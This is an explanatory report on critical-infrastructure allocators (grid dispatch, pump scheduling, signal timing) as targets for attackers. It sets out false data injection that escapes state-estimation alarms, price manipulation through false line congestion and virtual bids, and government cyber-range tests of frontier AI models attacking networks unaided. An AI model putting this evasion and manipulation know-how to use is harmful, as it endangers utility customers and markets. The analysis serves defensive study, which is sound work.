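# AI resource allocation in critical infrastructure as a target for attackers

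## How software decides who gets electricity, water and road space

Electricity grids, water networks and transport systems distribute limited resources, such as power station output, stored water and green-light time at junctions. An allocator is the software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), that decides who gets how much, when and by which route. Operators have used mathematical optimisation for these decisions for decades. More recently they have added machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. A few have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

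Security agencies are interested in allocators because one bad decision can affect a whole city or region. Discussions of the danger often mix up three kinds of attack: attacks on AI systems, such as feeding false weather data to a forecasting model; attacks carried out with AI, whatever the target; and attacks on infrastructure that involve no AI. How much an attacker could gain by manipulating an allocator depends on what the allocator decides and whether anyone checks the decision before it takes effect.

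### The four parts of an allocation decision

An allocator needs information about supply and demand, such as tank levels, traffic counts or a forecast of tomorrow's electricity use. It also has an objective, most often the lowest cost or the least delay, and limits it must not exceed, such as the capacity of a power line. It uses these to produce commands, such as starting a generator, stopping a pump or holding a train.

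The data this software works from is usually imperfect. A grid operator cannot measure every point of its network, so it relies on state estimation, which calculates the condition of the whole network from many imperfect measurements. It also has to forecast tomorrow's demand. Sound optimisation does not correct bad inputs. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, erroneous input data to the dispatch program caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT treats this as a data quality problem and does not mention attackers.

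Commands take effect through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike the office IT that handles email and billing. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that each run equipment such as a pump or a valve, do much of the direct work. Above them, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many sites and lets staff send instructions from a control room. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of progress in the United States, reports that 93% of North American water utilities have a SCADA system.

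An allocator usually works some way above the PLC. It sets a target, say a tank level for six in the morning, and the PLC switches the pump to reach it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts the equipment into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA at level 2, site-wide supervision at level 3 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Machine-learning predictors typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that staff have exported from the OT network. Some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models themselves, for tasks such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads.

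### Committing and dispatching power stations

Electricity is the most demanding case, because a grid stores very little energy of its own and supply has to match demand from second to second. Operators split the decision in two. Unit commitment settles, usually a day ahead, which power stations will be running. Economic dispatch then settles how much each running station produces, at least cost. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, set out both in their basic form. Unit commitment is the problem:

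minimise C(p) + S(u)

subject, in every hour t, to

sum of p(g,t) over all generators g = F(t)

u(g,t) × Pmin(g) ≤ p(g,t) ≤ u(g,t) × Pmax(g)

Here p(g,t) is the output of generator g in hour t, and u(g,t) is 1 if the generator is running and 0 otherwise. C is the cost of generating, and S is the cost of starting and stopping. F(t) is forecast demand, and Pmin and Pmax are a generator's minimum and maximum output while running. Other constraints limit how much output can change from one hour to the next, and how soon a generator can stop after starting or start again after stopping.

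Scheduling generators is a hard problem because each one can be on or off in each hour. Three generators over 24 hours allow 2 to the power of 72 schedules, about five billion trillion, before the constraints rule most of them out. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in parts of 15 US states and in Manitoba. It has about 2,000 generating units, according to *Operationalizing Uncertainty*, a presentation by one of its managers (Campbell, 2026).

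Economic dispatch is simpler:

minimise C(p)

subject to

sum of p(g) over the running generators = D

Pmin(g) ≤ p(g) ≤ Pmax(g)

D is the actual demand. Commitment is based on the forecast, but dispatch has to meet the actual demand using only the stations that commitment has left running. If those stations cannot meet D, the dispatch problem has no solution. In the model that Chen and colleagues used, the operator then turns to load shedding, deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

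A small grid with three 100 MW generators shows how the two steps fit together. Generator A costs $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), B costs $40 and C costs $90, and C takes hours to start. The operator also keeps some generating capacity or flexible demand in reserve to cover errors and sudden losses. Here the reserve equals 3% of forecast demand, the share Chen and colleagues used in a simulation with Swiss load data.

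Suppose the forecast for one hour is 220 MW. Reserve adds 6.6 MW, so the operator needs at least 226.6 MW of running capacity. Generators A and B together offer only 200 MW, so C must run too, and the operator has to order its start hours in advance. If demand matches the forecast, dispatch uses the cheapest capacity first, taking 100 MW from A, 100 MW from B and the remaining 20 MW from C, which leaves C with 80 MW to spare. Excluding start-up costs, the hour costs $2,000 + $4,000 + $1,800, or $7,800.

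Generators A and B can cover demand and reserve up to a forecast of about 194 MW, so C stays off. Just above that, the operator must start C. A small change in the forecast can thus change the whole schedule, and a false forecast can leave a needed generator off when a later dispatch order cannot start it in time.

The grid's frequency shows from moment to moment whether supply and demand match. It falls when demand exceeds supply, because the spinning machines in power stations slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. Large deviations trip protective equipment and can cut off customers or damage machinery. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps the frequency at 50 Hz. According to NESO's *Volta programme*, its control room does this by instructing generators and other providers to raise or lower their output or consumption.

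Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. The three-generator grid would fail this test because any two of its generators can supply at most 200 MW, so the operator would have to import 20 MW or cut off that much load. A reserve of 3% covers a modest forecast error but not a lost generator, so real operators hold enough additional reserve to replace their largest unit. They apply the rule to power lines too. When one line fails, its power immediately shifts to the others, so the dispatch has to leave spare capacity on them. Checking every such failure takes much more computation, and ERCOT reports that it has to limit the scope of these studies in real time because they take so long.

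### Water and transport

Water and transport operators solve problems of the same shape, with different quantities in each place.

| Decision | Information | Objective | Limits | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump scheduling | Forecast water use, tank levels, electricity prices | Lowest pumping cost | Minimum and maximum tank levels, pressure | Start, stop or slow a pump |
| Reservoir releases | Stored volume, forecast inflow, needs downstream | Reliable supply, sometimes hydropower income | Flood level, minimum river flow | Open or close gates |
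| Signal timing | Vehicle counts, queue lengths | Least delay | Minimum green and pedestrian times | Lengthen, shorten or reorder phases |
| Vehicle dispatch | Vehicle positions, requests | Shortest wait | Vehicle range, crew hours | Send a vehicle to a place |
| Rail rescheduling | Train positions, delays, blocked track | Least total delay | Track, platform and crew availability | Hold, reorder, reroute or cancel trains |

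Pump scheduling is the allocation problem most like unit commitment in electricity. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling* (Islam, Yao and colleagues) defines it as minimising operating costs while keeping tank levels between a safe minimum and a safe maximum. The tank makes a wrong forecast less urgent than it is in electricity, because the level drifts for a while before anyone runs short and staff have time to notice. On road and rail, separate interlocking equipment prevents conflicting green lights and conflicting train routes whatever the allocator proposes. A bad timing plan or running order therefore mostly causes delays, though these can be serious for an ambulance.

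### Where AI enters

AI is most often used in the first of the four parts, forecasting. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, three kinds of neural network predicted Swiss electricity demand with an average error of 1.5 to 1.7% on clean data. Operators often buy forecasts from outside firms and have to decide which to trust. In *LAF-Net*, Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues trained a neural network on the past errors of two forecasting firms that serve MISO, so that it could weight their forecasts differently for each hour of the next day. In a test on March 2025 data, the combined forecast had an average system-wide error of 1,018 MW, compared with 1,618 MW for the better firm. The test also showed how large the errors in ordinary forecasts can be, since both firms' forecasts for the daily peak were too low by an average of about 1,700 MW or more.

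A second use of AI is to speed up the optimiser or replace it. Operators solve nearly the same unit commitment problem several times a day, and the stored solutions make good training data. Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* reports a method that learns from earlier rounds and solves unit commitment about 12 times faster than conventional software. MISO took part in successful tests of an early version. Engineers can also replace the optimiser with a surrogate model, a neural network trained to imitate the slower program and give an approximate answer almost at once. A conventional optimiser enforces its limits explicitly, but a surrogate only learns to imitate the results, so its answers may break those limits unless something else checks them.

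Learned control drops the separate forecasting and optimisation steps. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. Water engineers want this because, as *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) explains, some older methods need too much computation for large networks, while others plan many steps ahead from observed patterns and cannot handle the unexpected. Islam and colleagues warn that learned pump controllers can violate safety constraints in service, even when their designers accounted for them during training.

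Language models are the newest of these tools. As assistants, they answer staff questions or summarise alarms, and as agents, they carry out a series of steps on their own. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) presented an alarm tool that runs its AI model on the operator's own premises. In August 2025, ERCOT listed a broader possible use, in which a language model reads live grid data and recommends emergency actions, including load shedding. ERCOT described its adoption of AI as slow, partly because engineers find the models hard to interpret.

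### How much authority the AI has

The same allocation model can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how its output is used. In an advisory role, the model informs a person who makes the decision. Under human-approved action, it prepares a specific command and waits for someone to accept it. Under automatic action, it sends each command without anyone approving it first, although staff may watch and intervene.

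The best-documented case of machine learning directly influencing a large grid is at MISO. Its model forecasts what MISO calls net uncertainty, which is the combined effect of errors in the load, wind and solar forecasts, generator breakdowns, and unplanned changes in imports and exports. The model then labels the risk as low, medium or high. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes how MISO uses these forecasts to set reserve requirements in its day-ahead and real-time markets. The model therefore changes one of the limits within which the optimiser chooses which stations run. In the three-generator grid, raising the reserve requirement from 3% to 5% would bring C into service at a forecast of about 190 MW instead of 194 MW.

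MISO's staff can adjust what the model recommends. MISO (2024) describes the model's threshold for the next-day schedule as a recommendation and assesses the optimiser's plan against it. During a winter storm in January 2024, the model correctly flagged high risk, but staff recalled worse storms in earlier years and raised the additional reserve from 900 MW to 1,600 MW (MISO, 2024). The risk label can also depend on how MISO counts risky hours. Campbell gives the example of 16 March 2026, which rated only medium at its peak hour but received a final label of high once MISO counted the risky hours across the whole day. RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* reports that MISO admitted its risk predictor needed improvement after six missed predictions.

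Another MISO tool monitors the wind and solar forecasts that outside firms supply and triggers a switch to another supplier's forecast when one is missing, unstable or poor. Campbell credits it with avoiding wind forecast errors of up to about 350 MW. Before any generator receives a command, the switch has already changed the information that reaches dispatch.

In Britain, conventional optimisation software dispatches electricity, while AI tools for this work are still being designed or prototyped. NESO's *Balancing programme* describes the Open Balancing Platform, in service since December 2023, which includes a tool that prepares dispatch instructions in bulk and a rule-based version for wind farms. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* sets out a plan for control-room engineers, from April 2026, to define the limits for a congested part of the grid and for the optimiser to work within them.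 A more ambitious framework of linked optimisers, which NESO is developing with Alphabet's innovation lab, is at the design stage. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists its outputs as an architecture plan, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. NESO has also built a prototype that forecasts reserve needs. According to Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, experts set the level of risk they will accept, and the model recommends a reserve and shows engineers what contributed to it.

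Language-model agents now advise on daily grid operations in California. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night agents analyse the next day's requests in under eight minutes, checking them against the grid model and past cases before reviewers start work. Khuhro also states that reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority. Khuhro is an executive at the company that sells the system, so the account is not neutral.

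That authority is most useful when reviewers can see how the software reached its result. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that few utilities would be able to trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to run equipment by hand, leaving no manual fallback.

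Utilities have a financial incentive to use AI. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from dispatch optimisation at NextEra, a large American power company, and of up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting at Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility. Santee Cooper uses a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts, which, according to Google Cloud (2026), inform daily decisions about how to meet predicted demand. Santee Cooper's finance chief told Utility Dive that the utility wants to automate routine work but not accountability or risk management.

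In the water sector, the clearest case of automatic AI control is in treatment, where the software controls the quality of the water but not who receives it. The town of Drayton Valley in Alberta tried a reinforcement-learning system that monitors its treatment plant and adjusts chemical dosing throughout the day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters.

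AI that helps allocate water tends to have less control. SES Water, a supplier in southern England, piloted a system that learns from past dry and hot days to predict demand, and it uses the predictions to guide operational adjustments. United Utilities, in north-west England, went further with a pump-scheduling project that dates from 2018. Its head of innovation told Utility Week that the task was to predict demand, always have enough water, and move it around the region safely at the lowest energy bill. Automatic allocation may arrive first in wastewater. Rockwell Automation has announced a plan for Severn Trent, another English company, in which pumping stations would use forecasts to run independently, making room in the network before heavy rain and steering flow away from places prone to overflow.

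CISA counts systems that automate traffic flow among the operational technology (OT) that can harm people or property. Automatic allocation of road space came long before machine learning. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, continuously adjusts signal timings using data from detectors in the road. It uses conventional optimisation, and no engineer approves each change. Google's Green Light project, which was live at 70 junctions in 12 cities by October 2023, does use AI. It infers traffic patterns from Google Maps data and suggests changes to the timing plans, but the city's engineers decide whether to make them.

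## Why an attacker would choose the system that allocates

An attacker with limited money, skill and time has to choose between targets. One way to compare them is by the harm or gain to expect from each unit of effort:

target value = (consequence × chance of success) ÷ cost to the attacker

Consequence can mean megawatts of lost supply, hours of delay or money made. Cost includes labour, tools, gaining access and the risk of arrest. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004) used a similar measure in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*. Their program divides the estimated value of each part of a grid by the resources an attacker would need to disable it. They assumed that every attack succeeds, so their measure leaves out the chance of success.

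Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty power plants produce 20 MW each, and that attacking any one of them takes 10 units of effort. A single platform controls their combined 1,000 MW, and attacking it takes 100 units. Attacking the plants one by one would take 500 units, five times as much. If every attack has a 50% chance of success, attacking a plant yields an expected 20 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 1 MW per unit of effort, while attacking the platform yields 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 5 MW.

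The platform's lead is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Plants (expected MW per unit of effort) | Platform (expected MW per unit of effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 5 |
| Better defences cut the chance of success against the platform to 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Limits at each plant stop the platform from cutting output by more than a tenth | 1 | 0.5 |
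| Staff reject nine in ten of the platform's harmful orders | 1 | 0.5 |
| All the plants share one flaw, so each attack after the first costs 1 unit | 8.5 | 5 |
| The plants' controllers are open to the internet, so each attack costs 1 unit | 10 | 5 |

If the plants share a flaw, all fifty attacks together take only 59 units, which makes the plants a better target than the platform. An attacker can reach as much through identical equipment as through a central system.

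### The argument in six premises

The argument that allocators are especially attractive targets has six premises: one system reaches many assets, a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output, harmful orders can look like normal ones, harm can occur before people react, some attackers can profit, and attacks are getting cheaper.

Reach comes from centralisation, with or without AI. A conventional optimiser that dispatches a whole region's power stations has as much reach as a learned one. Reach can also be dangerous without an attacker. The UK government warns in a policy paper that organisations which standardise their digital systems build large networks with the same settings and weaknesses, so one mistake can have global consequences. AI adds to the problem when many operators buy forecasts or models from the same few suppliers.

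Allocation systems were also sensitive to small changes in input before AI. In the three-generator grid of the previous section, a 1 MW change in a forecast near 194 MW determines whether generator C's 100 MW is available. Trained models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong output. Engineers can inspect an optimiser's constraints to see where its decisions will flip, but a neural network has no readable list of such points.

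A large change in the schedule does not necessarily cause large harm, however. If the forecast is 194 MW and demand is 195 MW, generators A and B still cover it with 5 MW to spare. Customers lose power only when demand passes 200 MW, which takes a forecast error of about 3%, the size of the reserve. With a smaller error, the attacker changes only the schedule and perhaps the cost.

Harmful orders can look normal because an allocator's ordinary work includes leaving generators off, delaying a pump and lengthening a red light. Security software that searches for intruders or malformed commands has little to flag when the genuine allocator sends a permitted order. This is true of any allocator, but AI can make the problem worse. Staff who know that a learned controller sometimes makes odd but good choices have less reason to suspect tampering when it gives an odd order, and they may be unable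 to trace the order's cause afterwards.

Whether or not the system uses AI, an attacker could profit in a market where a false shortage raises the price for someone with electricity to sell, or where false demand earns a payment. Such an attacker may want the system to keep running, because a blackout would end the trade and start an investigation.

### How fast harm arrives

An electricity grid can be harmed within seconds. How fast its frequency falls after a sudden loss of supply depends on the energy stored in its spinning machines. In a 50 Hz grid whose machines store 120,000 megawatt-seconds, a sudden shortfall of 1,000 MW initially makes the frequency fall by 50 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 120,000), or about 0.2 Hz per second. No control-room engineer can diagnose a false order that quickly, so grid designers rely on automatic responses to protect the grid.

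Some electricity decisions take effect more slowly. A false day-ahead forecast leads to a bad unit commitment, which may do no harm until the next evening's peak. Staff have hours to notice that too little generation is scheduled, although they may have less time than they think if the generator they need takes hours to start.

A bad traffic signal timing plan can block a junction within minutes. If 900 vehicles an hour arrive at a single-lane approach and the plan lets through only 600, the queue grows by five vehicles a minute. At 7 metres per vehicle, it fills a 200-metre block in just under six minutes and starts to obstruct the junction behind. An operator watching cameras can notice this and restore an older plan, but clearing the queues takes longer than correcting the error.

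Stored water gives people the most time. A tank with 6,000 cubic metres above its safe minimum can supply a town that uses 500 cubic metres an hour for 12 hours after the pumps stop. Reservoir levels change over days or weeks. Pressure can change much faster than stored volume, so an allocator that controls pumps directly needs limits that account for this.

AI matters here mainly because it removes a person from the process. If California's grid operator let its outage-assessment agents approve requests automatically, the physics of the grid would not change, but reviewers would lose the time they now have to disagree.

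### Models of an attacker and an operator

Operations researchers have studied the choice of targets since well before utilities used machine learning. In their attacker-defender models, the attacker moves first and disables some components, and the operator then makes the best use of what remains. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, write the general problem as:

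maximise over x in X: the minimum over y in Y(x) of c · y

Here x lists the components attacked, and X is the set of attacks within the attacker's resources. y lists the operator's decisions, such as the output of each generator, and Y(x) is the set of decisions still possible after the attack. The costs c include a heavy penalty for unmet demand. The attacker therefore looks for the attack that makes the operator's best response as costly as possible.

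The three-generator grid shows why the operator's response matters. Suppose demand is 190 MW, C is already running and an attack disables A, the cheapest generator. Before the attack, the cheapest mix of A and B cost $5,600 an hour. Afterwards, the operator takes 100 MW from B and 90 MW from C, which costs $12,100 an hour. The cost more than doubles, but every customer still has power.

Salmeron and colleagues applied a model of this kind to a standard test grid with 2,850 MW of demand. One plan for a team of six attackers immediately cut off 1,373 MW, or 48% of demand. Another cut off only 1,258 MW but did more total harm because the damaged equipment took longer to repair. When the program counted all the energy lost until repairs were complete, it found a third plan that deprived customers of 557,712 MWh. Protecting two substations reduced the worst loss it could find to 272,160 MWh, slightly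 less than half as much. Real losses could be higher, because the search may not have found the worst attack and the model ignores the cascading failures that can follow in the first moments after an attack.

The researchers also joined two copies of the test grid and doubled the attackers' resources. Larger attacks mostly caused less than twice the losses seen on the single grid, perhaps because the connecting lines gave the operator more ways to move power. Very small attacks caused more than twice the losses, apparently because the attackers could concentrate on the weak points of one half. They caution that this pattern may not hold for other grids.

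These models assume that the attacker can predict the operator's response perfectly and will use that prediction to do the most damage. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong but defend them as prudent, since a real attacker with worse information can do no more harm. They also point out that ranking assets one by one is flawed, because the best single target may not belong to the best pair. An allocator's value to an attacker therefore depends on what else the attacker can disable.

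An attacker's aim need not be the opposite of the operator's. In *On the solution of the bilevel programming formulation of the terrorist threat*, Arroyo and Galiana (2005) generalised the 2004 model to let each side have its own objective, so the same mathematics can describe an attacker who wants to make money.

All of these models depend on an operator who responds well. Salmeron and colleagues considered only physical attacks and assumed that the SCADA system was secure. If the attacker corrupts the allocator instead, the operator's best response is no longer available. Let z be the false information the attacker feeds in, Z the set of falsehoods that would escape notice, and y(z) the plan that looks cheapest to an allocator that believes z. The attacker's problem becomes:

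maximise over z in Z: the true cost of y(z)

The allocator still minimises cost, but for a situation that does not exist. If true demand on the three-generator grid is 220 MW, destroying generator C would leave A and B with 200 MW, and the operator would have to cut off 20 MW of load. A false forecast of 190 MW would have the same effect without damaging equipment or sending any generator an invalid order, because C would be switched off when the demand arrived.

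A corrupted allocator is usually easier to recover from than a physical attack. Staff who discover the false forecast can start C within hours, whereas the slowest repairs in the 2004 model took 32 days. Physical attacks therefore better suit an attacker who wants lasting damage, unless the false orders themselves damage equipment. Corruption can last longer when its effects are subtle. ERCOT's long-unnoticed data errors suggest that an allocator would be more useful to a patient attacker with a financial motive than to one who wants a blackout.

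An attacker could also combine the two methods. A grid that has just lost a major line needs its dispatch software to reroute power, so false data would do more harm then than during normal operation. The 2004 model would underestimate the harm from such an attack, because it assumes the operator has accurate information about the damage.

### What AI does to the cost of an attack

The sixth premise concerns attackers' use of AI, so it applies to every target, including those that use no AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

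The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the most capable models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack without human help. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, a task that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range designed around operational technology (OT), but it got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

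AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. In both ranges, the model started with access to the network and faced no defenders. The institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

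In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

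AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that Zero Energy represents an enterprise network. The result is therefore strong evidence about the office IT that an attacker might have to cross to reach an allocator, but much weaker evidence about what a model could do with pumps or generators after reaching the allocator.

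Tests closer to industrial equipment give more mixed results:

- The security firm Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of them produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models managed only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign model with downloadable weights reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. The models received information about their targets and had only to plan, not to carry anything out.
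- Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of PLC to another. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and it ended by disabling the device, as Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports. That is cheap by the standards of specialist labour, but an attacker who wanted quiet control of the device would have failed.
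- The testing company Irregular sets models security tasks on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any task at the highest level of difficulty.

Attackers have started to use AI tools, though mostly against old weaknesses. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it linked to freely available attack software and cheap open models. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency's head expects AI-powered attacks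 on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026).

Making attacks easier does not by itself make allocators more attractive than other targets. If AI halved the effort required for every attack in the starting case, a plant would offer 2 MW per unit of effort and the platform 10 MW, so the platform would still offer five times as much. However, more attackers would be able to target the platform. An attacker with 60 units of effort available could at first attack six plants but not the platform, which would require only 50 units after the halving. On the other hand, AI agents are well suited to repeating similar work, so they may reduce the effort of attacking fifty plants by more than they reduce the effort of attacking one unusual, well-defended platform.

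### Easier targets, spare capacity and human review

Many attackers don't need an allocator because they can reach the equipment directly. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies issued a joint warning in August 2026 about attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Attacking an exposed controller can take little skill, and its owner may be a small utility with no security staff. In the table, cutting the cost of attacking a plant from 10 units to 1 is enough to make the plant twice as good a target as the platform.

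An attacker who wants publicity, a ransom or local disruption has no good reason to target an allocator, since flooding one pumping station is enough. An attacker who wants to affect a whole region at once or influence a market price has more reason to. Breaking into fifty small sites creates many more chances of discovery, and compromising a single PLC usually has no effect on prices. Such attackers are probably few, but they include the best-resourced ones, for whom the extra effort of attacking an allocator matters least.

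Engineering margins are a second reason for doubt. Grids hold reserve and follow the N-1 rule, tanks hold hours of water, and roads have spare capacity outside the busiest periods. Ordinary forecast errors are already large, as MISO's experience shows. The error introduced by a false forecast would have to exceed what operators plan for to do much more than raise costs, although it could add to an ordinary error in the same direction.

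Operators size many margins for accidents. Ten independent errors of about 100 MW each, some too high and some too low, partly cancel out and typically combine to about 316 MW, which is 100 times the square root of ten. Ten deliberate errors of 100 MW in the same direction add up to 1,000 MW. Brown and colleagues argue the same about physical components, writing that infrastructure which survives any single random failure "may not survive an intelligently malicious attack". They do not test allocators, so their work shows only that a margin against accidents does not prove that a system is safe from an attacker. The size of the remaining gap depends on the network.

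A third objection is that much of the AI in infrastructure only advises staff, as with Google's signal timings and California's outage reviews. If staff reject nine in ten harmful recommendations, the platform in the table becomes less attractive to an attacker than a single plant. This objection greatly weakens the claim that AI has already made allocation a prime target, because the systems with the most direct control over allocation, such as dispatch software and SCOOT, mostly use conventional optimisation rather than AI.

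Human review protects only the decisions that people examine. An engineer who approves a schedule seldom checks every number in the forecast behind it. An attacker who corrupted MISO's reserve model or its forecast-switching tool would influence the schedule before it reached the engineer. The engineer would then see a plausible plan and have no obvious reason to reject it.

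## Misleading the system with false measurements and forecasts

An attacker can make an allocator decide wrongly without breaking into it, by feeding it false measurements or other false inputs. Engineers call this false data injection. Research on it began with measurements of the grid's current condition, which involve no AI, and later spread to forecasts made by neural networks.

### How a control room checks its meters

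State estimation finds the network condition that best fits the meter readings. Operators install more meters than they strictly need so that they can check the readings against one another.

A simple example is a substation with one incoming line, two outgoing lines and a meter on each. Apart from small losses, the power going in must equal the power coming out. If the meters show 101 MW going in and 60 MW and 40 MW coming out, at least one of them is slightly wrong. The usual method is to find the flows that balance while minimizing the sum of the squared differences from the readings. If the meters are equally accurate, the estimates are about 100.7 MW in, and 60.3 MW and 40.3 MW out.

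The differences that remain between readings and estimates are called residuals. The program takes the square root of the sum of their squares and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold, which is 3 MW in the table.

| Case | Readings: in, first line out, second line out (MW) | Estimate for first line out (MW) | Combined residual (MW) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meter error | 101, 60, 40 | 60.3 | 0.6 | No |
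| One false reading | 101, 80, 40 | 73.7 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Two false readings that agree | 121, 80, 40 | 80.3 | 0.6 | No |

In the last case, the estimate for the first line is 20 MW too high, yet the residual is exactly the same as with correct readings. This is because the check detects inconsistencies between meters, and the two false readings don't create any.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a network of any size. They used a simplified model of power flow:

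m = Hs + e

Here m is the list of readings, s is the unknown state of the network, and e is the meter errors. H is a table of numbers, fixed by the layout and electrical properties of the lines, that gives the reading each meter should show for any state. If ŝ is the estimated state and τ is the alarm threshold, the readings pass when:

‖m − Hŝ‖ ≤ τ

Now let c be any false change to the state, and add Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate moves to ŝ + c, and the residual becomes:

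‖(m + Hc) − H(ŝ + c)‖ = ‖m − Hŝ‖

The false part cancels out. If the honest readings would have passed, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

An attacker would not need to control every meter, because a false change at one point mostly affects nearby readings. In a standard test network with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling 10 meters was enough in most cases to set one part of the estimated state to a wrong value of the attacker's choice.

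### What the attacker would have to know

The figure of ten meters out of 1,122 rests on the assumption that the attacker already has H. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that H changes often, because crews take equipment out for maintenance and other equipment fails, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also tamper with meters in guarded substations or alter the readings on their way to the estimator.

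The 2009 paper warned that undetected errors could grow in later processing and cause large blackouts. Two years later, the same researchers were more cautious, writing that the effect depends on how operators use the estimate, that experienced staff may notice something odd, and that the attack might have limited impact on large grids, where the simplified model is less accurate.

That last limitation can be overcome. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent result for the full, nonlinear equations of power flow. The attacker then also needs a good estimate of the grid's present state, because the false part Hc, which is the same whatever the grid is doing in the simplified model, depends on that state in the full one.

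An attacker with this much knowledge and access has probably already broken into the control centre or its communications, and might have simpler ways to do harm. False data injection makes most sense for an attacker who wants the operator to keep trusting the displayed data.

### Moving a market price

Money is one reason to want that. In many electricity markets, the price at each place is the cost of supplying one more MWh there. Suppose power costs $20 per MWh in the western half of a region, and the only generator in the eastern half costs $90 per MWh. One more MWh in the east then costs $20 while the line between the halves has room to bring it from the west, and $90 once the line is full.

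False readings that make the line look full would therefore raise the eastern price by $70 without any real shortage. Markets also let traders take purely financial positions, called virtual bids, in which they buy or sell at the day-ahead price and reverse the trade at the real-time price. A trader who bought 50 MWh in the east and sold 50 MWh in the west, both at $20, would make $3,500 in that hour.

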